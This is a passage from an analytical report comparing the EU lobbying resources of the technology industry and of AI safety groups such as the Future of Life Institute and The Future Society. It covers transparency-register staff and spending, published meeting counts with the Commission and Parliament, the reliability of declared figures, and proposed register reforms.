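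If five missing safety groups were added, each with as many lobbyists as the Future of Life Institute, the safety groups' total would rise to 22.6 FTE and the ratio of industry to safety lobbyists would fall to about 39 to 1. The gap would be much smaller, but industry would still have a very large advantage.

A more serious weakness is that the industry's 890 FTE, like its spending, cover all digital law, while the safety groups work almost entirely on AI. If a quarter of the industry's lobbying time went to AI, it would outnumber the three safety groups 35 to 1 in FTE, and if a tenth did, 14 to 1. The two sides would be equal only if the industry spent about 0.7% of its lobbying time on AI, which is hard to believe because AI is a frequent subject of its meetings with the Commission.

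The entries also differ in date. The industry figure is from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's is from May 2025, and The Future Society's is from September 2024, just after the AI Act entered into force. The figures for EDRi and BEUC are from before the Commission proposed the Act. The old figures probably make the non-profits look smaller than they are. If EDRi's lobbying staff had doubled since 2020, the ratio of 54 to 1 in the table would fall to about 40 to 1.

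Finally, neither side's total includes the staff of the consultancies it hires, who appear in the consultancies' own entries. LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA* shows that the Future of Life Institute paid this large Brussels consultancy, formerly called Dentons Global Advisors, between €100,000 and €199,999 in 2023 for work on the AI Act. DGA declared 65.75 FTE and client income of at least €5.6 million that year, or about €85,000 per lobbyist. At that rate, the institute's fee might have paid for one or two more full-time people.

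That would be a big addition to a team of 3.25. But technology companies also hire consultants, including the same ones. Pinterest paid DGA a fee in the same range in 2023 for work on the AI Act and three other EU laws. Discord, Reddit and eBay were also its clients, mainly for work on other digital rules.

### A comparison by cost

The safety groups' lobbying costs can be roughly estimated by assuming that each of their lobbyists costs as much as one in industry. Dividing the €151 million total that Stieffatre reports by 890 FTE gives about €170,000 per FTE. This is more than a salary because declared lobbying costs also include overheads and outside fees. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's 3.25 FTE would cost about €550,000 a year, The Future Society's 2 FTE about €340,000, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's 1.1 FTE about €190,000.

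The estimate for the Future of Life Institute can be compared with the institute's own figure for its EU lobbying costs, which it seems to have volunteered as free text in its register entry. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes the entry as putting its "annual spend on EU advocacy" at €446,619 for 2024, including salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors. This evidence is second-hand, and the website used an AI model to check the claim. The check also found that the website's staff figures for the institute, 2.5 FTE and five lobbyists, didn't match the entry's 3.25 FTE and six lobbyists, possibly because they came from different dates.

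The consultancy's entry makes the €446,619 more credible. It confirms that the institute hired the firm, DGA, and in January 2025 it still listed the institute as a current client. If the fee in 2024 was in the same range as in 2023, the institute would have had between €247,000 and €347,000 left for its own team, or roughly €76,000 to €107,000 per full-time equivalent. These are believable costs for policy staff in Brussels, although the calculation combines different years.

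The institute's figure is about a fifth lower than the estimate based on industry costs. That is fairly close for such a crude method, but it may work less well for other non-profits. Non-commercial registrants declared lobbying costs until September 2021. EDRi's came to between €55,000 and €73,000 per FTE, and BEUC's to between €101,000 and €111,000. Prices have risen since, but both were well below the current industry average of €170,000 per FTE.

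| Organisation | Lobbying costs | FTE | Cost per FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology industry, 2025 study | €151 million | 890 | €170,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | €446,619 | 3.25 | €137,000 |
| BEUC, 2019 | €2.5–2.75 million | 24.75 | €101,000–111,000 |
| EDRi, 2020 | €300,000–399,999 | 5.5 | €55,000–73,000 |

Multiplying every group's staff by €170,000 would give the three safety groups about €1.1 million in total. The ratio would still be 140 to 1, because the calculation multiplies both sides by the same amount.

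A better estimate uses the Future of Life Institute's own figure and, for the other two groups' 3.1 FTE, a cost per FTE ranging from EDRi's lowest to the industry average. On that basis, the three groups together spend between about €620,000 and €970,000 a year on EU lobbying. The industry's €151 million is between 155 and 245 times as much. The gap in money is therefore probably somewhat wider than the gap in staff, mainly because the industry spends more per lobbyist. It may be wider still, because the watchdogs count the lower end of each company's spending range. As with staff, though, only part of the industry's money goes to AI.

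The gap looks smaller between single organisations than between the totals. The Future of Life Institute declares spending of €446,619, about twice the average of about €206,000 for industry registrants in the October 2025 study. That average includes hundreds of companies and associations with very small budgets. The institute's spending is less than 5% of Meta's, which is at least €10 million.

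Together, EDRi and the two safety-minded organisations with published lobbying costs, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Future Generations, spent about €2.06 million on lobbying and advocacy. This total covers all their subjects and includes work outside Brussels. The tenth-largest technology-industry lobbying budget in the 2025 study was about the same size.

Non-profits have not always been so far behind the largest companies. BEUC, a consumer organisation, declared spending at least €2.5 million on EU lobbying for 2019. That was more than Apple or Amazon, whose declared budgets in May 2020 started at €2 million and €1.75 million, though BEUC lobbied on a far wider range of subjects. Both companies now declare at least four times as much as they did then. BEUC no longer has to declare a comparable figure, so the register can't show whether its spending has kept pace.

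### The Future of Life Institute in the German register

Non-profits on Germany's federal lobby register must declare their lobbying costs and staff as well as their donations and large donors. The EU register keeps these two kinds of financial data apart. The Future of Life Institute has been on the German register since January 2022, so readers can compare its German lobbying with its income.

| Year | Lobbying costs in Germany | FTE | Donations worldwide |
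| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | 0.08 | about €20.3 million |
| 2025 | €0 | 0.00 | about €38.5 million |

The 2024 figures come from the Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the institute's register entry as of February 2026. They cannot confirm the €446,619 in EU lobbying costs, because the German register excludes lobbying of the EU institutions. They do support the view that lobbying is a small part of the institute's spending. Its EU and German lobbying costs for 2024 totalled about €490,000, or 2.4% of that year's donations.

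The institute describes its German work as occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, especially members of the Bundestag. Much of this work isn't about the AI Act. The institute lists one specific proposal, that Germany start negotiating an international treaty on autonomous weapons, and also mentions stronger state capacity to deal with advanced AI.

0.08 FTE is about four weeks of one person's time in a year. The declared costs, at least €40,001, are too high to be mainly salaries. Most of the money probably went on events, travel or outside help, although the entry doesn't break it down. Digitale Gesellschaft, a German member of EDRi, declared more than twice the staff time (0.20 FTE) but less than half the costs (€10,001 to €20,000) for 2025 in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

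In the version of its entry that the Bundestag published in June 2026, the institute still names three people who lobby for it and describes the same meetings and events, but it declares no costs and no staff time for 2025. Perhaps it did too little lobbying in Germany that year to record. Its donations rose by about 90% in the same year, so an estimate of its German lobbying based on its income would have nearly doubled, while the declared amount fell to zero.

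## Who gets meetings with the Commission and Parliament?

Companies and trade associations get most of the published meetings with EU officials. In 2025 they had 69% of lobby meetings with commissioners' cabinets, and NGOs had 16%. The last full breakdown for AI is from 2023, when industry had 86% of the AI meetings with senior Commission officials.

Meetings are easier to compare than money because the EU institutions list companies' and charities' meetings in the same way. Comparing meetings over time is harder because the institutions have changed the rules on who must publish them.

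### Which meetings the institutions publish

The Commission has published details of its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists since 1 December 2014. Under the original rules, described in Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014), commissioners, their cabinet members and directors-general (the heads of the Commission's departments) had two weeks to post the date, place, organisation and topic of each bilateral meeting online. Reports on lobbying usually call these "high-level" meetings.

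For the next ten years, officials below that rank did not have to publish their meetings. The EU proposed, negotiated and adopted the AI Act in that period, so a company could meet the head of a unit working on the Act without the meeting appearing in the Commission's lists.

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082*, which the European Commission adopted on 4 December 2024, closed most of this gap. It applied from 1 January 2025 to everyone in a management post, down to heads of unit. The old rules covered around 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*, and the new ones cover more than 1,400, according to Kergueno.

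Officials must now also publish minutes that set out the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* requires the same of commissioners and their cabinets. Readers can therefore check what a company asked for as well as when it met them.

Both decisions exempt spontaneous meetings and social occasions. Like the register, they also exempt government contacts and replies to requests for expertise. Public events need no entry either. *Making sense of the new Commission's Working Methods* (2024), a briefing by DGA Group, the consultancy that the Future of Life Institute hired, predicted that having to publish minutes could make officials refuse meetings and gather information at events and policy dialogues instead.

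Parliament adopted a general publication rule earlier than the Commission, but its records are worse. At first, only the MEPs who steer a law through Parliament (rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs) had to publish their scheduled meetings, as EU Reporter explained at the time. In September 2023, after allegations of corruption, MEPs voted by 505 to 93 to extend the duty to all members, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Parliament's staff managers had to start registering meetings with outside representatives on 1 September 2025, as The Good Lobby's *More transparency ahead for EU Parliament staff* (2025) reported.

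MEPs do not always use an organisation's registered name when they log a meeting. Transparency International EU, for example, appears under its official name, "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe". Kergueno found that only slightly over half of MEPs use the official names. Researchers therefore can't reliably link Parliament's meetings to the type, country or budget of the organisations involved, although they can for the Commission's meetings.

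### The break in December 2024

Between December 2024 and late April 2026 the Commission logged 27,523 lobby meetings, more than in all of Ursula von der Leyen's first five-year term as president. The later figure includes the meetings of about a thousand extra officials, so it doesn't show that lobbying has surged.

*New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) compares the first four months of the new term with a similar period of the previous one. The number of published meetings rose from 2,183 to 5,813, a factor of 2.7, while the number of officials who had to publish rose by a factor of at least 3.5. The average number of published meetings per official therefore fell, as one would expect if heads of unit see fewer lobbyists than cabinets do. Lobbying may also have grown, but we can't tell from these totals.

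A valid comparison has to use the same group of officials, such as the cabinets, before and after the break. Parliament's totals have a similar problem, because most MEPs had no duty to publish their meetings in the previous term. MEPs logged 64,151 meetings in that entire term and almost as many, 63,518, in less than two years from June 2024.

### Big Tech's meetings in the first half of 2025

In their October 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted the five Big Tech companies' meetings from January to June 2025. 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings* quotes the results.

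| Company | High-level Commission staff | MEPs | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 43 | 49 | 92 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Google | 35 | 47 | 82 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 | 76 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Total in the study | 146 | 232 | 378 |

The companies' individual figures add up to 170 meetings with the Commission and 240 with MEPs, more than the study's totals. The most likely reason is that two or more companies sometimes attended the same meeting, and the watchdogs counted it once in the total.

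News reports on the study give two different rates. MLex, a regulatory news service, quotes the watchdogs as saying that Big Tech held "an average of three lobbying meetings a day", while Kroet quotes them as saying more than one a day. Both are right, because the lower rate covers only the Commission and the higher one covers the Commission and Parliament together. The Commission's 146 meetings come to 1.17 per working day, which implies about 125 working days. Over 125 days, the 378 meetings with both institutions come to 3.02 a day.

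The figure of three meetings a day is for five Big Tech companies combined and excludes weekends and holidays. Over all 181 days of the half-year, they had about 2.1 meetings a day, or an average of about three a week per company.

AppleInsider reports that AI was the most frequent subject, coming up in 58 meetings, ahead of data centres and cloud services (23), the Digital Services Act (17), the Digital Markets Act (16) and the planned Digital Fairness Act (16). The 58 seem to be among the 146 held with the Commission, which would mean AI came up in 40% of the Commission meetings.

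That 40% helps in estimating AI's share of the industry's lobbying. If the whole industry spent the same share of its lobbying time on AI, that would be about 356 of its 890 full-time equivalents, or 56 for every full-time equivalent at the three AI safety groups combined. This estimate is probably too high, because a meeting that mentions AI may be mostly about something else, and many of the industry's 733 registrants have less to do with AI than Google or Microsoft.

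Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario (2026) found in *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* that the same five companies held 458 meetings with 206 MEPs between President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and about May 2026. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had 101 over the same period, and the US mission to the EU had 46.

The 458 meetings average about 29 a month, compared with 39 a month in the watchdogs' count for early 2025. The companies may have met fewer MEPs later on, but the counts may also differ because Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario used data from a different compiler, the Brussels firm MEP Analytics. MEPs spell the same company's name in several ways in their records, so two compilers can easily get different totals.

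American organisations as a whole concentrated their meetings on the political centre. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, accounted for 35.6% of these meetings. The three groups furthest to the right hold 27% of the seats but accounted for 11.8% of the meetings.

### The *Financial Times* count

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published the year's most widely reported count of meetings, and Andersen summarises it. The count covers both institutions since the European election of June 2024. Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. Each had more than any European company, including TotalEnergies, Volkswagen and Airbus.

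The journalists matched names in the Transparency Register with the meeting records of the Commission and Parliament. They found errors and missing information in those records, went through the material by hand and checked some of the results. The newspaper calls its figures estimates. The gap between Google and Apple is probably too big to be an error, but the 18-meeting gap between Apple and Amazon is less certain. In the watchdogs' count for early 2025, Amazon had more meetings than either Google or Apple.

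Two environmental groups had more meetings than any of the three companies: WWF had 431, and Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, had 410. But many meetings don't guarantee influence or easy access. Andersen writes that environmental groups have struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy despite their many meetings. Transport & Environment complains that EPP members have become harder to meet.

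Only some of the technology companies' meetings concerned AI. Google had 22 meetings about the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to amend several digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation (GDPR). That is about 7% of its total, although the package did not exist for much of the period.

The newspaper also found about 29,000 meetings between MEPs and organisations that are not in the register. That number may include meetings with foreign embassies, which don't have to register, and with registered groups that an MEP logged under another name.

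According to the Emerce analysis that Kitson reports, American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each with the Commission, while European companies averaged 2.4. American companies made up 9% of all companies but had 19% of the meetings, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the most active.

### Companies, trade associations and NGOs

In 2025, companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' cabinets, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%, according to an analysis by the German news outlet Table.Media (summarised in The Good Lobby, 2026). NGOs' share had been 22% in von der Leyen's first term, from 2019 to 2024.

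An earlier Table.Media analysis, reported by the news site Brussels Signal, compared von der Leyen's first term with that of her predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker. It makes the fall look less unusual.

| Period | Companies and business associations | NGOs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juncker Commission, 2014–2019 | 67.5% | 15.9% |
| First von der Leyen Commission, 2019–2024 | 62% | 22.2% |
| Second von der Leyen Commission, 2025 (cabinets only) | 69% | 16% |

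In 2025, NGOs' share of Commission meetings was back to its level under Juncker. It had been higher in the first von der Leyen term, when climate policy was a priority and WWF had more Commission meetings than Meta.

Even then, NGOs had 2,747 meetings, only about 200 more than under Juncker, while companies had 1,600 fewer and business associations 1,500 fewer. Most of the rise in NGOs' share came from the fall in business meetings. If the number of NGO meetings had stayed the same, NGOs' share would still have risen to about 21%.

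The later fall in NGOs' share of meetings is probably real and not a result of the new publication rules. Kergueno looked at the meetings of all Commission managers, not just cabinets, and found that NGOs attended 16% of them in both April 2025 and April 2026, so adding a thousand officials to the lists made no visible difference to the share. This is slightly uncertain because the figures for the two earlier terms may include directors-general as well as cabinets.

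Access also varies by commissioner. The cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, who is responsible for simplifying EU law, had 84% of its meetings with companies or professional associations and 7% with NGOs. Airbus had the most cabinet meetings of any company, according to Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026). American companies as a group had more meetings than German or French ones, and the records list one meeting with a Chinese company.

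Five hundred of the more than 17,000 organisations in the register had 47% of all Commission meetings from December 2024 to April 2026. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests.

NGOs make up 27% of registrants but account for only 16% of meetings. However, many registrants never ask for a meeting, and the NGO category is very loose. One of the three meetings von der Leyen had published by April 2025 was with the World Economic Forum, which describes itself as an NGO but is best known for its annual gathering of business leaders and politicians in Davos.

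### Meetings about AI

Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings on AI separately in 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. Its researcher Bram Vranken reports the results in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In the year before the article was published, 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry. For MEPs the figure was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–2022.

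Business's share of Commission meetings on AI was far above the 62% it had across all subjects in that term. Vranken argues that Big Tech turned to the Commission and the member states in response to Parliament's decision that spring to regulate "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

The counts for 2025 and 2026 do not separate industry's AI meetings from those of non-profits. Kergueno found that 492 of the 5,813 meetings in the new Commission's first four months (8.5%) mentioned digital issues, such as the AI Act or enforcement of the Digital Services Act, while at least a third concerned climate policy. The count of 58 Big Tech meetings on AI does not include meetings with non-profits.

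The Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024, so calculating an up-to-date share would require searching the subject lines that officials write. A search for "AI" would miss a meeting listed under "digital policy" or "competitiveness", even if the participants discussed the AI Act at length.

LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings each for two safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, while Amazon had 43 in six months. The Future Society registered in 2018, but the meetings on its September 2024 entry go back only to August 2022.

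Five of The Future Society's meetings were about the AI Act. Three took place in October and November 2023, towards the end of the negotiations. In the other two, in March and June 2024, the group discussed how the Commission would apply the Act and set up the AI Office. All five were with members of cabinets, four of them with Werner Stengg. The remaining two entries have the same date (24 August 2022), subject ("strategic foresight"), official and cabinet, so they are almost certainly one meeting that LobbyFacts lists twice. That would make the real total six.

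The gap between individual organisations is narrower for AI meetings than in the overall totals. The Future Society had five AI meetings in just under nine months, which is quite good access for a group with the equivalent of two full-time staff working on EU policy. The average Big Tech company had about 12 in the first half of 2025, or roughly three and a half times as many per month. But the two periods differ, and The Future Society's came at the height of the AI Act's negotiation. Many more companies and trade associations than safety groups also ask for meetings.

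### What the counts leave out

Officials do not have to publish how long a meeting lasted, so a ten-minute call and a two-hour presentation each count as one meeting. They do have to give their own names, so readers can separate a commissioner's meetings from a head of unit's, but most totals combine the two. The Commission doesn't publish the lobbyists' names, so a visit from a chief executive looks the same in the list as one from a junior employee. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day in 2023, and a simple count would give those meetings the same weight as three calls between assistants and cabinet members.

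The lists also don't show who asked for a meeting, and the Commission's definition covers meetings that either side initiates. The Commission supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models and has its own reasons to invite them, so some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's meetings may have started with an official's request. If officials turn down a safety group's request, the lists don't record it. They therefore can't show whether NGOs have few meetings because they ask less often or because officials refuse them more often.

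Duplicates and joint meetings also inflate the totals. LobbyFacts warned in July 2024 that it was listing some meetings twice, apparently because the Commission had changed a detail after first publishing them. Integrity Watch EU counts a joint meeting once for each organisation present, which is reasonable for measuring access but overstates the number of meetings held. One duplicate accounted for a seventh of The Future Society's total, but would hardly change Google's 302.

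Group consultations are another way to reach officials. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) studied the first "Omnibus" package, which weakened EU sustainability rules for companies. They found that the Commission had relied on a few closed-door consultations in which large companies and those with American links were over-represented. They warn that the Commission's planned consultation rules set no transparency, balance or registration requirements for such sessions. The package did not concern AI, but the planned rules would also apply to future technology laws.

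The Commission's and Parliament's meeting lists don't cover lobbying of the national governments that vote in the Council, which is probably their largest omission. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha pressed their governments to oppose the rules for foundation models. Mistral AI's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, and Vranken credits him with a key role in France's opposition.

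In a more recent example, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official in March 2026. He had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, and he asked for time to discuss it. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) first published the email.

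## How far can the declared figures be trusted?

The declared figures are reliable enough to show that industry has far more lobbyists and money than the AI safety groups, but not to rank companies that declare similar amounts. Industry declares 140 times as many lobbyists as the three safety groups. If industry had only half as many as it declares and the safety groups had five times as many, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. Some entries contain larger errors than these, but hundreds would have to be wrong in the same direction to eliminate industry's lead.

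The known errors in industry's spending figures push in both directions.

| Source of error | Effect on industry's total | Size, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watchdogs add up the lower end of each range | Too low | About 6% for Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google combined |
| Entries describe a past year | Too low | About 8% for each year |
| Under-reporting | Too low | €2.45 million in nine entries corrected in 2025 |
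| Business groups registered as non-commercial | Too low | Unknown |
| Over-reporting | Too high, unless removed | €45.3 million in 13 entries cut or removed in 2025 |
| Membership fees declared twice | Too high | Probably no more than the trade associations' own budgets |

The 6% is based on each company's true spending being in the middle of its range. The error is larger for small registrants, whose ranges are wide relative to their budgets. The 8% is how much the registrants in the 2026 Lobby League raised their declared budgets in a year. The safety groups' entries are older still, which probably exaggerates the gap.

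Double-counted fees don't affect the €39.5 million declared by the five Big Tech companies, because that sum includes no trade association. They shouldn't affect staff numbers either, as each organisation lists its own people.

### How staff numbers expose a budget

One way to check a registrant's declared lobbying budget is to divide it by the number of lobbying staff it declares. The European Biogas Association, which has nothing to do with AI, declared a budget of €50,000 to €99,999 for 2024 and 12 full-time equivalents (FTE), according to LobbyControl. The association says the 12 consist of its chief executive, 7.5 FTE in policy, 1.5 in technical work and 2 in communications. Its budget comes to between €4,200 and €8,300 a year per FTE, far too little for a full-time salary.

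The technology industry declares about €170,000 per FTE, and the digital-rights network EDRi declared at least €55,000. At those rates, 12 lobbyists would cost between €660,000 and €2 million. The association says it paid three outside firms a total of €156,000, which is more than its whole declared lobbying budget. Its staff figure may be too high, since few chief executives lobby full time, but the fees alone show that the declared budget is too low.

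The food company Danone's entry has a similar problem. It declares a budget of €50,000 to €99,999, and a payment in the same range to one consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs. That leaves almost nothing for its Brussels office and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. Acumen's own entry doesn't list Danone as a client for that period. Until February 2026, Danone declared €400,000 to €499,999, which would be normal for a team of that size, so it may simply have picked the wrong range.

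A registrant that understates both its staff and its budget will pass this test. The Aerospace, Security and Defence Industries Association of Europe (ASD) declares a budget of at least €300,000 and 2.25 FTE, or at least €133,000 per FTE, which is believable. But it also says 18 employees spend between 10 and 50% of their time on advocacy, which amounts to between 1.8 and 9 FTE. The declared 2.25 is right only if nearly all of them are close to 10%. ALTER-EU (2015) had already complained about this association's entry.

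Some figures may be low because organisations differ on what counts as lobbying. CropLife, the European pesticide association, says the "vast majority" of its budget goes on other activities, such as scientific studies and advice to members. The register's definition includes research meant to influence policy, so two honest associations could declare very different sums for the same work.

### The 2025 complaint

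In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the register's Secretariat about 28 entries that they suspected of under- or over-reporting. The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending* reports that 17 registrants updated their figures, the Secretariat removed seven from the register, four confirmed that their figures were correct, and nobody received a penalty.

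Nine of the registrants had declared too little. Nestlé raised its figure by €850,000 and Yara, a Norwegian chemical company, by €600,000. The software company Oracle had also under-reported, probably by around €100,000.

The complaint led to changes totalling €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was an increase. Registrants cut €23.1 million from their entries, and the Secretariat removed entries that had declared another €22.2 million. The corrections therefore lowered the register's total by about €42.8 million.

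The watchdogs had already left out the most implausible entries, so this may not contradict their view that their totals are underestimates. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table*, a ranking published alongside the complaint, gives a total of €343 million for registrants declaring at least €1 million. It excludes 12 of the original 175 entries because their spending seemed implausibly high. One was Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support organisation that declared up to €2 million but had no Parliament passes or published meetings. The Secretariat later removed it.

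If all the later cuts and removals concerned entries like this, they would not lower the €343 million total. The increases would raise it by at most 0.7%. The watchdogs are therefore probably right that the total is too low, but proven under-reporting is only a small part of the reason. Their use of the lower end of each range matters more, because using the midpoint would add roughly €20 million.

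A total that includes every entry could easily be too high. The 13 cuts and removals averaged €3.5 million, while the nine increases averaged about €270,000. A company can't understate its spending by more than it spent, but a typing error, such as an extra zero, has no such limit. One uncaught error of €3.5 million would add about 2% to the €151 million that the whole technology industry declared.

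The complaint doesn't show how common either kind of error is, because the watchdogs picked entries that looked suspicious.

For the 2026 Lobby League, the watchdogs dropped 16 of 189 entries. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a Parliament pass. Most had few lobbyists and few or no high-level Commission meetings, and some had reported a sudden jump in spending with no sign of more lobbying. These are good reasons to doubt a declared budget of over €1 million, although the watchdogs made the final choice themselves.

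### Registrants in the wrong category

LobbyControl suspects that some business groups have wrongly registered as non-commercial, which would keep them out of the spending totals. For the 2026 League, the watchdogs added seven registrants from other categories because these appeared to be trade associations.

Declared interests can also be misleading for organisations registered in a commercial category. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl filed a complaint against ACT (The App Association), which claims to represent app developers but gets more than half of its funding from Apple.

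Some NGOs avoid naming their funders by choosing a commercial category. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that 1,207 of 3,529 registered NGOs (34%) said they represented their own or their members' interests, so they declared lobbying costs and didn't have to disclose who funded them. Some of these choices may be correct, but the auditors found no evidence that the Secretariat had systematically checked the choices of NGOs that registered before the 2021 rules. An AI safety group could register the same way, although The Future Society didn't.

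### The Court of Auditors' report

The European Court of Auditors analysed all 12,653 entries in the register as of October 2022 and looked more closely at 100 that seemed risky. It concluded that the register is useful, but that its gaps make lobbying less transparent. In Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points out shortcomings of EU's Transparency Register*, the lead auditor, Jorg Kristijan Petrovič, warns that the register could become a "paper tiger".

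Few entries lacked figures. The Court of Auditors found 27 without the required lobbying costs and five duplicate entries. Accuracy is much harder to check because there is usually no outside record of what a company spends on lobbying. EU grants are an exception, as the Commission keeps accounts of what it pays. The auditors could compare 135 declared grant figures with those accounts, and only six matched. Differences in timing may explain some of the mismatches, but the low match rate is a reason to doubt the figures that nobody can check.

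The Secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022. Between 2019 and 2022 it checked an average of 34% of registrants a year. Its software gives each entry a risk score based on problems such as inconsistent staff and financial data. But the Court of Auditors found that the Secretariat didn't systematically use these warnings to choose which entries to check. If it still doesn't, that would help explain why the European Biogas Association's entry stayed online for at least six months.

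The Secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year in that period, mostly after routine checks or because they had missed their annual update. Only six removals followed a complaint and investigation.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found in February 2024 that the Secretariat had mishandled two investigations. According to BEUC's *The Transparency Register*, the Ombudsman recommended, among other things, that the Secretariat check doubtful information against independent or public sources. In a reply that the Ombudsman published, the Secretariat said it already used all publicly available sources, within the limits of its powers.

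The Commission and Parliament attributed the faults the auditors found mainly to the switch to the new entry format. The European Commission (2024) said the Secretariat couldn't check entries systematically until that transition ended in April 2022. This is a fair explanation for missing data, but not for the errors the watchdogs found in 2025 and 2026.

The institutions accepted some recommendations and rejected others. The Commission declined to require its directors to meet only registered lobbyists, but eight months later it extended that rule to all managers down to heads of unit, which was more than the auditors had asked for. All three institutions refused to publish unscheduled meetings with lobbyists, and the Commission argued that such a duty would be impossible to enforce in all cases.

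The auditors had also criticised the Secretariat for having no rules of procedure for sharing work between the institutions. The Secretariat now has such rules, according to the EU Transparency Register, and the register's *Documents* lists them as published in August 2026.

The institutions accepted a recommendation to check every registrant at least once every three years. With 17,500 registrants, that means about 5,800 checks a year, over a third more than the Secretariat averaged during the audit period. The Secretariat also has to check every new application, and the register gained more than 4,000 registrants in 2025.

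### The watchdogs' own position

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are campaign groups, so large corporate totals help their case. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) describes the organisation as "a research and campaign group" that wants to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policymaking. Neither organisation takes EU funding, so they don't depend financially on the institutions they criticise.

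They do report errors that make industry's spending look too high, and they remove the affected entries from their rankings. They also publish their data, including the entries they left out, so critics can recalculate the totals.

The Lobby League's results still depend partly on how it classifies registrants. It puts each company or association in one sector, using what it calls "common sense" when several could fit. Technology leads finance by €6.25 million, so moving two average-sized registrants out of technology could put finance first. This matters for the claim that technology is the biggest spender, but hardly affects the comparison with AI safety groups.

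The way the watchdogs selected registrants biases the League's growth figures upward, so the 57.8% increase for technology is probably too high. They chose registrants that declare at least €1 million in 2026 and then looked up what the same registrants had declared in 2020. This method leaves out a company that cut its budget from €1.5 million to €900,000 but includes one that made the opposite change. The counts of 2021, 2023 and 2025 avoid this bias because each adds up the whole industry's budgets afresh.

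Corporate Europe Observatory's own declaration looks plausible. According to LobbyFacts' *Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, it declared €100,000 to €199,999 and 2.75 full-time equivalents (FTE) for 2020, or between €36,000 and €73,000 per FTE. That is well below the technology industry's average but similar to EDRi's figure that year.

The watchdogs' work includes less of industry's side. The League's chapter on misreporting quotes explanations from some associations' register entries, but no direct comments from the companies it accuses. This is a weakness, because a registrant may have a good answer. Four of the 28 registrants challenged in 2025 told the Secretariat that their figures were correct.

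### Proposed reforms

The watchdogs want a law that makes registration compulsory and punishes false declarations. LobbyControl (2024) also proposes a "lobby control authority" to supervise the EU's ethics and lobbying rules. *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), a statement by Green member of the European Parliament Daniel Freund, similarly calls for a mandatory register and an ethics body for all EU institutions.

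Several member states already have penalties. Germany can fine registrants up to €50,000 for intentional violations and Austria up to €60,000, while Ireland can impose a fine of up to €2,500 or up to two years in prison. The Commission told the auditors that it wasn't clear such systems work better than the EU's. The auditors hadn't compared the register with other possible models, so they hadn't tested this.

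Fines would also need to reflect a lobbyist's size. A €50,000 fine is 0.5% of Meta's declared minimum of €10 million, but 2.5% of The Future Society's entire 2023 budget. Losing access may deter a large company more than a fine, though it doesn't necessarily stop the company from lobbying. Parliament withdrew Amazon's access passes in early 2024 after the company refused scrutiny of its warehouses, and Amazon has since raised its declared lobbying budget.

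The European Parliament (2024) argues that it can't legally tell elected members whom to meet. This is an obstacle to a rule for members, but a law could instead require lobbyists to register, as Germany's does. The Council of the EU (2024) warned that publishing unscheduled meetings might encourage lobbyists to leave the register and rely on such meetings. That risk would be smaller if lobbyists had no legal right to leave.

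The watchdogs' other main proposal is to require every registrant to declare the same financial information, including a lobbying budget. This would help most in comparing industry and AI safety groups, and it is clearly feasible, since non-profits declared their lobbying costs until 2021. The figures would still depend on judgements, such as whether a group counts its campaigns as lobbying. If applied consistently, the rule would also make trade associations name their large funders.

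Neither reform seems likely soon, because national delegations see no need to revise the 2021 agreement. According to the Council of the EU, a month before the delegations discussed the agreement, the top officials of the three institutions, who oversee the register, had endorsed a review that found it was working well. The Council's presidency noted that the institutions could still improve the register within the existing rules.

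## What did each side win in the AI Act and its code of practice?

Industry had more resources but won only part of what it wanted. Its first aim was to keep general-purpose AI models out of the AI Act, and it failed, but it got lighter duties for most models and avoided compulsory outside checks. In the code of practice, industry got weaker wording on discrimination and copyright, and the AI safety groups got a detailed chapter on severe risks.

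### The dispute over general-purpose AI models

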